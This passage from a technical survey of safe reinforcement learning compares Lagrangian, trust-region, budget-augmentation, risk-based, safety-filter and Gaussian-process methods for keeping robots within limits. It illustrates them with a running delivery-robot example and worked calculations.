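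They therefore give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training. Once deployed, the delivery robot would keep alternating between its two speeds. Under their assumptions, the long-run average cost stays within the budget with probability one, and the loss of return is at most proportional to the step size.

### Damping the oscillations

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as the output of a controller. The standard update adds up past excess costs, which control engineers call integral control and know to be prone to oscillation. They added two further terms:

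λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds immediately to a violation. The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises the penalty weight while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the budget.

They tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move among hazards. Proportional control damped most of the oscillations while keeping returns high. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and returns fell. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting its limit.

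With K_P = 100, the delivery robot would reach the tie after 35 updates instead of 45. It would still alternate between speeds afterwards, because its cost is either 0 or 0.1, never 0.05. PID control helps with oscillations caused by slow learning, but it can't create a policy with a cost between these two values.

Oscillation is still a problem. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that it is frequent in methods that learn from stored experience. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. PID is a special case of this controller, which has so far run only in simulation.

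Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change how the algorithm calculates the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the λ that minimises L is zero if the cost is below the budget and as large as the algorithm permits if it is above. Adding a quadratic term in λ smooths the jump, but λ still stays at zero until a violation occurs. Their method, SDLA, instead chooses the λ that minimises

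τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where R and C are now the return and cost of a whole run, c is the average cost, and τ and β are settings. The result is positive whenever c + m > d, where m is an average cost that gives more weight to runs with high returns. If the agent's most rewarding runs are also costly, the penalty starts before the average cost reaches the budget. If every run costs the same, it starts at half the budget.

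On a simulated four-legged robot, SDLA cut the share of training updates over budget from 38.7 per cent with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7 per cent, with almost the same final reward. On a two-legged robot, the share fell from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent. SDLA kept average harm within the budget in all 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees only camera images. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 15 of them, and its PID version exceeded it in nine, but never by more than 5 per cent.

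The convergence proof covers only policies stored as tables, and the early warning works only when harmful behaviour brings higher returns. The delivery robot's collisions happen on its lowest-return trips, so m is almost zero and the penalty would start only after a violation. The formula also means λ can be at most β times the excess. With the default β of 0.1, λ could not exceed 0.005 at speed 1.25, but slowing the robot requires 22.5. A designer would have to raise β to about 450 or rescale the rewards, which brings back some of the tuning that multipliers were meant to avoid.

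### Keeping each update within the budget

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the budget to every policy update. It looks for a new policy π near the current policy π_k by solving

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A is how much more return an action brings than the policy's average action in that state, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The averages of A and A_C use states that the current policy visits, so they are reliable only for policies similar to it. The last condition therefore limits the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the current policy's. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

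Suppose the robot aims for a speed of 0.4 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.016. By a straight-line estimate, the expected cost would reach the budget of 0.05 at an aim of 0.54, but the true cost there would be 0.066. With δ = 0.01, the trust region limits the aim to 0.414, where the estimated cost is 0.0193 and the true cost is 0.0195.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

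d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so the guarantee can be very loose. They also derive an update that keeps the cost within the budget exactly, but its steps are too small to be practical.

Stooke and colleagues point out that CPO needs a slow search at each update, and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier Safety Gym comparison. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also ranked Lagrangian methods first for safety and CPO-type methods second. CPO is still a basis for new algorithms, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

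*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trust region but changes the direction of the update. The algorithm first finds the small change to the policy that would most reduce the combined objective of return and cost. It then calculates the gradient at this worse policy and applies that gradient to the original policy. The aim is to be pessimistic about what the actor doesn't know, by updating the policy as if its parameters were plausibly worse than they look.

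The main effect is on rare actions. Suppose the robot aims for 0.3 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and drives at 0.6. In a simplified analysis of a single action, with a typical setting, a bad result pushes the policy away from that speed about 30 per cent harder than the ordinary gradient would, and a good result pulls the policy towards it about 24 per cent less strongly. At 0.4, a much more common speed, the difference is about 1 per cent.

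Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to CPO, PID Lagrangian and two other methods, and it improved safety, return or both on the four tasks they tested. It also made runs with very high cost rarer. However, on the two-legged walker, the 95th percentile of cost stayed near one fall per run, so they reported the 80th percentile instead.

The method's pessimism is less closely tied to ignorance than the theory suggests. If the size of the shift stays fixed, the method becomes more pessimistic over time, even though the agent has more data. A version that shrinks the shift as data arrive also beat the ordinary algorithm, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping the shift fixed.

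### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, object to average budgets altogether for the most dangerous tasks. A plane that lands safely with probability 0.99 may not be safe enough, and a car that keeps to its lane "on average" could cause a catastrophe. Their method applies the budget to every run by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z = d and updates after each step according to

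z ← (z − c)/γ_c

where c is the step's cost and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large fixed penalty at each step instead. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any standard algorithm.

A single collision would exceed a budget of 0.05, so the robot would always drive at 0.5. The method is more useful when a run can include some harm. Suppose the robot crosses two corridors and may collide at most once. It can drive at 1.25 in the first corridor, then continue at 1.25 if it hasn't collided or slow to 0.5 if it has. Its average return is 12.275, compared with 12.5 without a limit and 8 if it never risks a collision. A policy that doesn't take the remaining budget as an input can't make this adjustment.

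Sootla and colleagues prove that an infinite penalty enforces the budget with probability one, provided some policy can meet it. In practice, the penalty is finite and the guarantee is only approximate. The agent also must exceed the budget before it receives the penalty, so the method doesn't prevent violations during learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the starting budget during training to reduce these violations.

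Later results for Sauté are mixed. In comparisons by Yu, Song and colleagues, a PPO version of Sauté stayed within the average budget on all five simulated-robot tasks but exceeded it in 11 of the 18 HASARD settings. On one Safety Gym task, Mani and colleagues found that Sauté had the lowest cost rate of the existing methods they tested. They did not test it on tasks with a budget of zero, where any cost is a violation and there is no remaining budget to track.

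### Limits on bad runs and on the chance of failure

A limit on average harm treats a policy that causes 10 units of harm in every run the same as one that causes 100 units in a tenth of runs and none in the rest. A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the harm, here the average over the most harmful fraction α of runs, distinguishes between them. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 10 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

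Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this limit within SAC. *GIN* (2022) describes how its cost critic predicts a Gaussian with mean Q_C and standard deviation σ_C. The algorithm then requires

Q_C + (σ_C/α) φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) ≤ d

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. A learned safety weight plays the part of the multiplier. For the robot at 1.25 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 0.63, while the true CVaR is 1, because every trip in the worst tenth ends in a collision. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption by learning the quantiles of the cost.

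For a single yes-or-no failure with probability p no greater than α, the CVaR is p/α, so a CVaR limit of 0.05 at α = 0.5 is the same as an average limit of 0.025. Under this limit, the robot could drive at 1.25 on only a quarter of its trips, for an average return of 4.56. A CVaR limit therefore adds something to an average limit only when the amount of harm varies from run to run.

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two CVaR methods, including Yang and colleagues', had fewer violations than methods that limit the average cost. But more caution doesn't always give better results. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) ran WCSAC at α = 0.9, which is close to limiting the average, because that setting had given the best reward and cost in earlier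 experiments.

Another option is to limit how often violations occur. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) limits the probability of a violation at each step, and argues that this suits safety-critical tasks better than a budget for total cost. This is still a limit on an average cost, where each step has a cost of 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. The designer has to account for the length of a run, since a 1 per cent chance of a violation at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Geibel and Wysotzki avoided this problem by limiting the probability of ever entering an error state.

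Low-risk states can also offset dangerous ones in any average over states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a network to give each state its own multiplier. Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier and can penalise safe states near hazards. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise the network.

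### Staying within an average budget while learning

If the agent already has a policy that costs less than the budget, it can mix that policy with new ones. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a pessimistic upper bound U on a new policy's cost. If U exceeds the budget d, the agent uses the known policy, whose cost is g, with probability

ψ = (U − d)/(U − g)

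Suppose the robot knows that driving at 0.5 never causes a collision, so g = 0. Before it has any data about 1.25, U is 1, so it must drive at 0.5 on 95 per cent of its trips. As it learns that the true cost at 1.25 is 0.1, this share falls towards the 50 per cent of the coin-tossing policy, and the robot stays within its average budget throughout.

Li and colleagues also cover the case where such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it. The agent may exceed the budget during an initial estimation phase, while it searches for a safe policy. After that, with high probability, every policy it uses meets the budget. The total violation is therefore bounded by a constant, however long the agent continues to learn.

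The proof applies only to finite sets of states and actions, so a robot with continuous speeds would first have to restrict them to a finite set. The number of episodes the proof requires also grows with the fourth power of the length of a run, the square of the number of states, and the number of actions. For 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, the product of those factors is a billion. Even then, "zero violation" refers to expected cost, so the delivery robot could satisfy it and still collide on one trip in 20.

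### Disasters within the budget

The main criticism of this approach is that it limits only expected harm. With a budget of 0.05 collisions per trip, the robot can average 50 collisions per 1,000 trips and still satisfy its constraint. If each collision might kill someone, few people would accept such a policy just because its average was within budget. Setting the budget to zero rules out collisions under the final policy, but not during learning. In the earlier example, λ would rise by 1 per update, and the robot would have about 230 collisions before it slowed to a speed of 0.5.

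The second part of the criticism is that the penalty rises too late. An ordinary multiplier grows only after harm has exceeded its limit, so the agent has to cause harm to learn how heavily to penalize it. Stooke and colleagues note that the standard convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which can allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect. Derivative control and SDLA can raise the penalty earlier, but they still need data on harm. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) says that Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning without a dynamics model, but that SAC-Lagrangian lacks formal safety guarantees.

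Defenders reply that the approach works where stricter methods can't be applied. Stooke and colleagues point out that a designer often can't specify which states or actions to forbid, so the agent has to learn to avoid hazards from experience. A Lagrangian method needs only a cost signal and a limit on expected cost, not a dynamics model, a known safety boundary or a safe initial policy. It scales to robots with many joints and agents that learn from camera images. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines it with planning through a learned model.

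The reply is strongest when harm adds up and people can tolerate some of it, as with wear on a robot's joints. A budget for average harm then limits what the owner cares about, and a few early violations in a simulator do no damage. But the budget can at best make a collision rare, so if a collision must never happen, the agent needs a way to reject dangerous actions before taking them.

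## Checking every action before it is carried out

Many control engineers place a safety filter between the policy and the motors to rule out even a first collision. The filter checks each proposed action and changes any that fall outside the safe action set. It does this whether the action comes from a trained policy or from exploration noise, so the protection begins with the first trip.

For the delivery robot, the filter lowers any speed above 0.5 to 0.5, so the robot never collides, even while it tries speeds at random. With the Lagrangian method and a budget of zero, the robot collided about 230 times before it slowed down. However, the filter limits the average return to at most 4, compared with 5.125 for the coin-tossing policy and 6.25 with no limit. The filter also ignores how likely the danger is. If only one floor in a million were wet, it would still hold the robot to 0.5, reducing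 the average return by about 15 per trip.

All of this assumes that the filter has the right limit, and most of the work in this field goes into finding it.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) generally defines an action as provably safe if every state it can lead to respects the limits and itself offers at least one provably safe action. A system that starts in a state with a provably safe action can therefore stay within its limits for as long as it runs. Calculating exactly where an action can lead is usually too hard, so the methods overestimate the set of possible next states. They may reject some safe actions, but they never accept an unsafe one if the model is right.

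### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided modelling the whole system. Their safety layer predicts only a few safety signals, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, and only one step ahead:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c(s) is the signal's present value, and g(s) is a vector that gives the effect of each component of the action on the signal. A small neural network outputs g(s), and least squares fits it to recorded transitions. The layer then looks for the action closest to the actor's proposal μ that keeps the predicted signal at or below a limit C:

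minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If the proposal breaks the limit, the closest allowed action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there is along g. So a = μ − λg for some positive λ. Putting this into c + g·a = C gives

λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)

A negative λ means that the proposal was already within the limit, and the layer then leaves it alone.

Suppose a server room is at 20 degrees and must not exceed 22, and the action sets the extra load on two racks. Each unit of load warms the room by 1 degree if it is on the first rack and by 2 degrees if it is on the second. The actor proposes loads of 2 and 1, which would bring the room to 24 degrees. Then λ = 2/5 = 0.4, the loads become 1.6 and 0.2, and the predicted temperature is 22 degrees. The second load is reduced by twice as much as the first because each unit of it has twice the effect on the temperature.

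With several limits, the layer calculates a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This gives the right answer if at most one constraint is active, meaning that it restricts the corrected action. This assumption can fail in corners. Suppose a robot has one metre of free floor to the east and one to the north, and proposes to move three metres east and two north. The layer shortens the eastward part to one metre but leaves the northward part at two, so the robot hits the north wall. Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble near corners in their tests, but they suggest treating the smaller of two distances as a single signal. A general-purpose solver would handle both limits but require more computation.

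They tested the layer with DDPG on four simulated tasks, in which a ball chased a target inside a box or a spaceship steered between walls. Over ten training runs per task, the agent with the layer never broke a limit. They also tried DDPG with a penalty for going near the walls, using six widths for the penalty zone. It broke limits at every width, and the best width differed from task to task. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they found it.

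The count of zero violations excludes the episodes used to train the layer. Those were 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended early if the agent broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues had in mind companies that already have such logs and a cautious controller that takes over before any damage occurs.

A linear model suits quantities that change smoothly, but the delivery robot's collision risk jumps at a speed of 0.5. A straight line through zero, fitted to records of random speeds, would estimate the collision probability as about 0.07a. If the limit on that probability were zero, the robot would stand still, and if it were 0.05, the robot would drive at up to 0.71, which is in the unsafe range. Looking one step ahead is also not enough for a vehicle that needs several steps to stop. Dalal and colleagues dealt with momentum by starting corrections early, 0.05 from each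 wall in a corridor of width 1.

### Looking further ahead

A control barrier function h(s) deals with momentum more systematically. It is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, write the condition on each action as

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), with α above 0 and at most 1

Each step may therefore use at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. Suppose h is the distance to a wall, α is 0.25 and the robot is 2 metres away. It may then advance up to 0.5 metres in this step and, if it does, up to 0.375 metres in the next, so it never reaches the wall.

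For a vehicle with momentum, h must depend on speed. If the brakes slow a car by 4 metres per second every second, the car needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, so a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus v²/8. One metre from the wall, h is 0.5 at 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, h is −0.125, which means a crash is unavoidable.

Many machines are control-affine, meaning that the rate of change of the state is linear in the action, though not in the state. The continuous-time barrier condition is then a linear constraint on the action, and standard software can quickly find the nearest action that meets it. Finding h is harder, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, especially when obstacles move.

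A predictive filter instead searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal, respects the limits throughout, and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, that set might contain all states in which it is standing still. The car carries out the first action and then plans again. If no new plan exists, it follows the rest of the last one, which still brings it to a stop. Moving obstacles are again a difficulty, because a stationary car isn't safe if something can drive into it.

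Robust invariant sets allow most of the calculation to be done before the machine starts. From every state in such a set, some action keeps the next state inside it, whatever disturbance occurs within a stated bound. Suppose a quantity x must stay between −1 and 1, and its next value is x + a + w, where a is the action and w is a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2. At x = 0.7, the filter allows an action of up to 0.1, because 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1. When the state has several dimensions, Krasowski and colleagues describe the possible next states with zonotopes, symmetrical shapes built from a centre and a list of vectors. Checking that a zonotope lies inside the safe set takes only a few matrix operations, but preparing the set for this check takes too much computation when there are many dimensions.

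### Projection, replacement and masking

When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the designer can choose what the machine does instead. Suppose the delivery robot proposes a speed of 1.25 when only speeds from 0 to 0.5 are safe. Projection moves the proposal to the nearest safe speed, 0.5. Replacement swaps it for a speed known to be safe, such as 0.25, or for a random speed in the safe range. Masking prevents unsafe proposals by rescaling the policy's range, 0 to 2, onto the safe range, so that an output of 1.25 means a speed of 0.31.

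These choices affect what the agent learns. Projection moves unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent tries boundary actions far more often than others. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the set, which encourages exploration but makes it harder to exploit what the agent has learned. Masking keeps the shape of the policy's own exploration, but it requires the whole safe set in a convenient form, while replacement can work with one safe action.

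Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in 2022 on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five common algorithms with ten runs each. Every filtered agent stayed within its limits, while the unfiltered ones still broke them at the end of training. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the solver with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommended projection mainly to people who already had a barrier function or a predictive filter.

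The ranking applies to the methods of that time. The masking used for continuous actions was a first attempt that required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range. The lasting result is that subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changed an action helped both projection and replacement, and raised their average reward above that of the unfiltered agents.

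### Action aliasing

The penalty helps because projection turns different proposals into the same action. Proposals of 0.8 and 1.25 both become 0.5, so both earn an average of 4. An accurate critic gives them the same score, so its slope between them is zero, and an actor that follows the slope has no direction in which to change its proposal. This problem is known as action aliasing.

This does not hurt the delivery robot, because 0.5 is the best safe speed. If half of all floors were wet, however, the best speed would be 0.25, with an average return of 1.25, while driving at 0.5 would have an average return of 0. An actor that initially chose a speed of 1.25 would drive at 0.5 on every trip and have no slope to follow toward slower speeds. When an action has several components, the actor loses the slope only in the directions that projection removes, and can still move along the boundary.

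*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies how the problem depends on where the designer places the filter. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic scores the proposed action and has to learn from data that 0.8 and 1.25 lead to the same result. If the filter is treated as the last layer of the policy, the critic scores only the corrected action, and the chain rule multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's slope to give the actor's slope. At the corrected action of 0.5, the critic's slope is 6, but the filter's slope is 0 because its output doesn't change when the proposal moves from 1.25 to 1.26. The actor's slope is therefore 6 × 0 = 0.

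In theory, both arrangements have the same best achievable return, because the machine carries out the same corrected actions either way. For random policies whose critic scores only states, as in the A2C algorithm, even the individual updates are identical. The arrangements differ for deterministic actors such as TD3's. A filter inside the policy always cancels the slope, but a filter in the environment cancels it only if the critic is perfect. A learned critic is never quite flat, and its errors may by chance leave a useful slope.

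The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. With a weight of 1, a proposal of 1.25 incurs a penalty of 0.5625 and one of 0.8 incurs 0.09, so the reward again favors slowing down. If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the slope that the filter cancels. Designers therefore add the squared distance directly to the actor's loss, which can push proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second critic that predicts the sum of future penalties for each proposed action. Because it takes later interventions into account, it can also steer the actor into the interior of the safe set.

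They tested these versions on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot that had to find its way round obstacles, and a building's battery and heat pump. These are the average returns with TD3, at the best of four penalty weights:

| Task | Filter in environment | The same, with penalty | Filter in policy | The same, with distance loss | The same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
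| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy did much worse than placing it in the environment on three of the four tasks, as the theory suggests. With a remedy, it did as well or better, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Returns varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. With the filter in the environment, even the best penalty weight lowered the return on the pendulum and building tasks, and the largest weight lowered the pendulum's return to −45.5.

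A penalty can also make the policy less dependent on its filter. On the quadrotor, it cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46. Without the penalty, an actor may keep proposing 1.25 indefinitely, and the robot would then collide on every wet floor if the filter were removed after training.

### Restricting only the movements towards a limit

Some filters interfere more than they need to. ATACOM, a method for robots with known dynamics, adds a slack variable to each constraint, equal to the robot's remaining distance from the limit. It then changes the robot's actions so that the constraint value plus the slack always equals zero. As the slack shrinks, the same policy output moves the robot less towards the limit. The calculation uses only matrix operations, so it needs no solver. An earlier version has fine-tuned policies on a physical robot.

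However, ATACOM also shrinks movements away from the limit, so a robot near a wall has difficulty leaving it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called ATACOM-DC that corrects this. It first cancels the system's own drift towards the limits. It then calculates how the proposed action would change each constraint value, and applies the restriction only where the value would rise. If a wall is just to the robot's left, ATACOM-DC slows a move to the left but leaves a move to the right unchanged.

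Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated air hockey and on a quadrotor that followed a target around a pillar, with 15 runs each. ATACOM-DC learned faster and generally performed better by the end. It violated the constraints somewhat more often in the first stage of training, when it allowed more movement, and about as often or less often later. When the method had to learn the constraints from data, the benefit was clear if the policy controlled the arm's velocity but not if it controlled the acceleration.

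The guarantee assumes a perfect model, but in the air hockey test, the model of the full robot arm left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. The faster movements that ATACOM-DC allowed led to small violations.

### Building the check into the value function

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to separate filters on other grounds. If the task policy takes no account of safety, it keeps pushing against the boundary and the filter keeps pushing back, so the machine jitters. They combine reward and safety in a single value function. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is positive within the limits and negative outside them. Leaving out the averages over next states, a safety critic learns

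S(s, a) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), S(s′, a′) }

where a′ is the action the current policy would take next. With γ close to 1, S is roughly the smallest margin that the agent will meet from now on. The joint value is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + max Q(s′, a′), S(s, a) }

so the safety value caps the return. The full method also assumes that an adversary picks the worst disturbance at each step.

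Suppose an action has a return of 100 but leads to a margin of −1. Its joint value is about −1, so any safe action ranks above it. The cap can also distort the choice between safe actions. An action with a return of 10 and a smallest margin of 0.5 would score 0.5, while one with a return of 8 and a smallest margin of 0.6 would score 0.6 and be chosen instead. Multiplying the margins by 100 solves this, because the two actions then score 10 and 8. Rao and colleagues prove that a multiplier of (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ) is always enough, where R is the largest reward and δ is the smallest safety value of any safe policy before scaling. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1,010. A multiplier this large can make training unstable, so in practice they raise it as far as they can while keeping training stable.

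The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions. Under further assumptions, once the learned values rank the safe actions above the unsafe ones, later learning preserves that ranking and converges to the best return a safe policy can achieve. The proofs don't guarantee safety before that point, because the agent starts without a safe set and must learn one from experience.

JointSAC, the neural-network version, lacks the strict guarantee. In 11 simulated environments with an adversary disturbing the robot, its highest average cost after training was 0.03 per run. A conventional learned safety filter had similarly low costs in most environments, but reached 0.35 and 0.21 in two versions of a walking task. JointSAC also earned more reward than the filter in all but one environment. Lagrangian methods sometimes earned more reward than JointSAC, but usually with more violations. These results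 are good evidence that an agent performs better when it learns the task and the limits together, though a critic that scores safety can still be wrong.

### Learning the filter's model from records

CAPSULE keeps the separate filter and learns its model in advance. Narava and colleagues trained an ensemble on a million recorded transitions, with each member predicting a change in state of f(s) + g(s)a and a noise level σ(s). The filter then looks for the smallest correction that satisfies

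h(s + f(s) + g(s)a − pσ(s)) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε

where f, g and σ are averages over the ensemble and p sets the size of the safety margin. The slack ε is zero whenever a safe action exists. Otherwise the filter accepts the smallest breach it can find. A further network learns from past corrections and adjusts the policy's proposals first, so that the filter has less to do.

CAPSULE was tested on three simulated robots with speed limits, over five runs each. It broke the limits less often than three methods that constrain average cost, even when those methods' cost budgets were set to zero, and earned similar returns. It didn't eliminate violations, and the count excludes any that occurred while the million transitions were being collected.

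The safety margin is the weakest part of the design. It is based on the average noise the ensemble members predict, not on how much they disagree, so it may not grow where data are scarce. The printed formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. This is cautious if h increases with the state, but for a speed limit, h decreases as speed rises. With a limit of 2, a predicted speed of 1.9 and a margin of 0.2, a cautious filter would check a speed of 2.1, but the formula gives 1.7. If the code follows the formula, the margin made the filter more permissive, and the good results came from the model's average prediction.

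### When the model is wrong

A filter's guarantee holds only if its model is right, and even a small error can void it. Suppose the delivery robot's filter sets the speed limit at 0.51 instead of 0.5. A policy that proposes 1.25 then drives at 0.51 on every trip and collides on every wet floor. The result is about 100 collisions in 1,000 trips, as many as with no filter, though at a lower speed. Projection is especially vulnerable to such errors because it moves every proposal above the limit to the edge of the supposed safe set.

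Krasowski and colleagues accept that provable safety requires a model that covers everything relevant the real system can do, allowing for both its randomness and what the designer doesn't know about it. They say the approach doesn't apply where nobody has such a model. Engineers can check a model against recordings of the real machine, but this doesn't test it under conditions missing from the recordings. The sensors must also measure the state to within known error bounds. In practice, designers often weaken the safety requirement so that collisions caused by others don't count as violations if the machine can't avoid them.

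Robust designs allow for error by planning for the worst case within a stated bound. If the designer knows the robot's limit only to within 0.1, the filter has to cap the robot's speed at 0.4, and the average return falls from 4 to 3.36. An uncertainty of 0.3 lowers the cap to 0.2 and the return to 1.84. In the example with x between −1 and 1, if the bound on the disturbance rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the system must move back by at least 0.2 when x = 0.7. If the bound is above 1, no action is provably safe at any x.

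Describing the error in more detail can recover some of this loss. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) argues that many methods overlook how a model's error depends on the action, which can make the robot too cautious or the guarantee invalid. For example, if the error grows with speed, a single bound for all speeds will be too wide for slow driving or too narrow for fast driving. Designers can also estimate the bounds from data, but the guarantee then depends on how well those data represent the conditions the robot will meet. A robot limited to 0.4 by its filter also has the pessimist's problem, because it never collects the data that would show the cap is too low.

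## Starting from behaviour known to be safe and extending it

An agent can start with behaviour that someone already trusts, collect data while following it, and use the data to show that slightly different behaviour is also safe. For example, many researchers would let a cautious robot's speed limit rise as evidence comes in.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) hold in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, as García and Fernández do, that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the system. Researchers who extend known safe behaviour usually assume that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, and that the system is smooth enough for data about one action to carry over to similar actions.

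### Raising the speed in small steps

Suppose the delivery robot practises on a floor that is always wet, and a sensor measures its clearance, the distance to the wall when it stops. The true clearance at speed a is 1 − 2a metres, which reaches zero at the limit of 0.5, but the robot isn't given the formula or the limit. It has made one trip at a trusted speed of 0.1 and measured a clearance of 0.8 metres.

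A Gaussian process can estimate the clearance at other speeds. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of smooth functions, with a prior mean m and a kernel k(z, z′) that sets how closely the values at two points are related. After measurements y at points Z, the estimate at a new point z has this mean and variance:

μ(z) = m(z) + k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m(Z))

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z)

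K contains the kernel values between the measured points, k(z) contains those between z and the measured points, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. Near a measurement, the mean is close to the measured value and the variance is small. Far from all measurements, both return to their prior values.

For the robot, take a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation of 1 metre, almost no measurement noise, and a bell-shaped kernel whose correlation falls to 0.61 for speeds 0.5 apart. The estimates, plus or minus two standard deviations, are then as follows:

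| Speed | Clearance after one trip at 0.1 | Clearance after a second trip at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 ± 0.40 | 0.60 (measured) |
| 0.3 | 0.74 ± 0.77 | 0.38 ± 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 ± 1.10 | 0.18 ± 0.31 |

The robot may try a speed if the lower end of its range is above zero. After the first trip it may try 0.2 but not 0.3, and after the second it may try 0.3 but not 0.4.

The SafeOpt algorithm (2015) applied this idea to Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose which settings of a machine to test next. It required that performance never fall below a critical value. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated safety from performance, because an aggressive controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot a limit. Their version tests only settings that meet every limit with high probability,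 and they used it to tune a quadrotor's controller. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, point out that such methods work only for policies with a few adjustable numbers, which rules out most neural networks.

Two standard deviations was an arbitrary choice. Vignola and colleagues use a theorem that gives a multiplier,

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within β standard deviations of the mean at every point and after every episode. B is an upper limit on the function's complexity, which the designer has to know in advance. The information gain γ is the most that the measurements so far could have reduced the uncertainty, and d is the number of state components. Even with B as low as 1, a measurement noise of one centimetre and δ = 0.05, β is about 5.1 after the robot's first trip. The robot could then go no faster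 than about 0.18 on its second.

### Regions from which a system recovers

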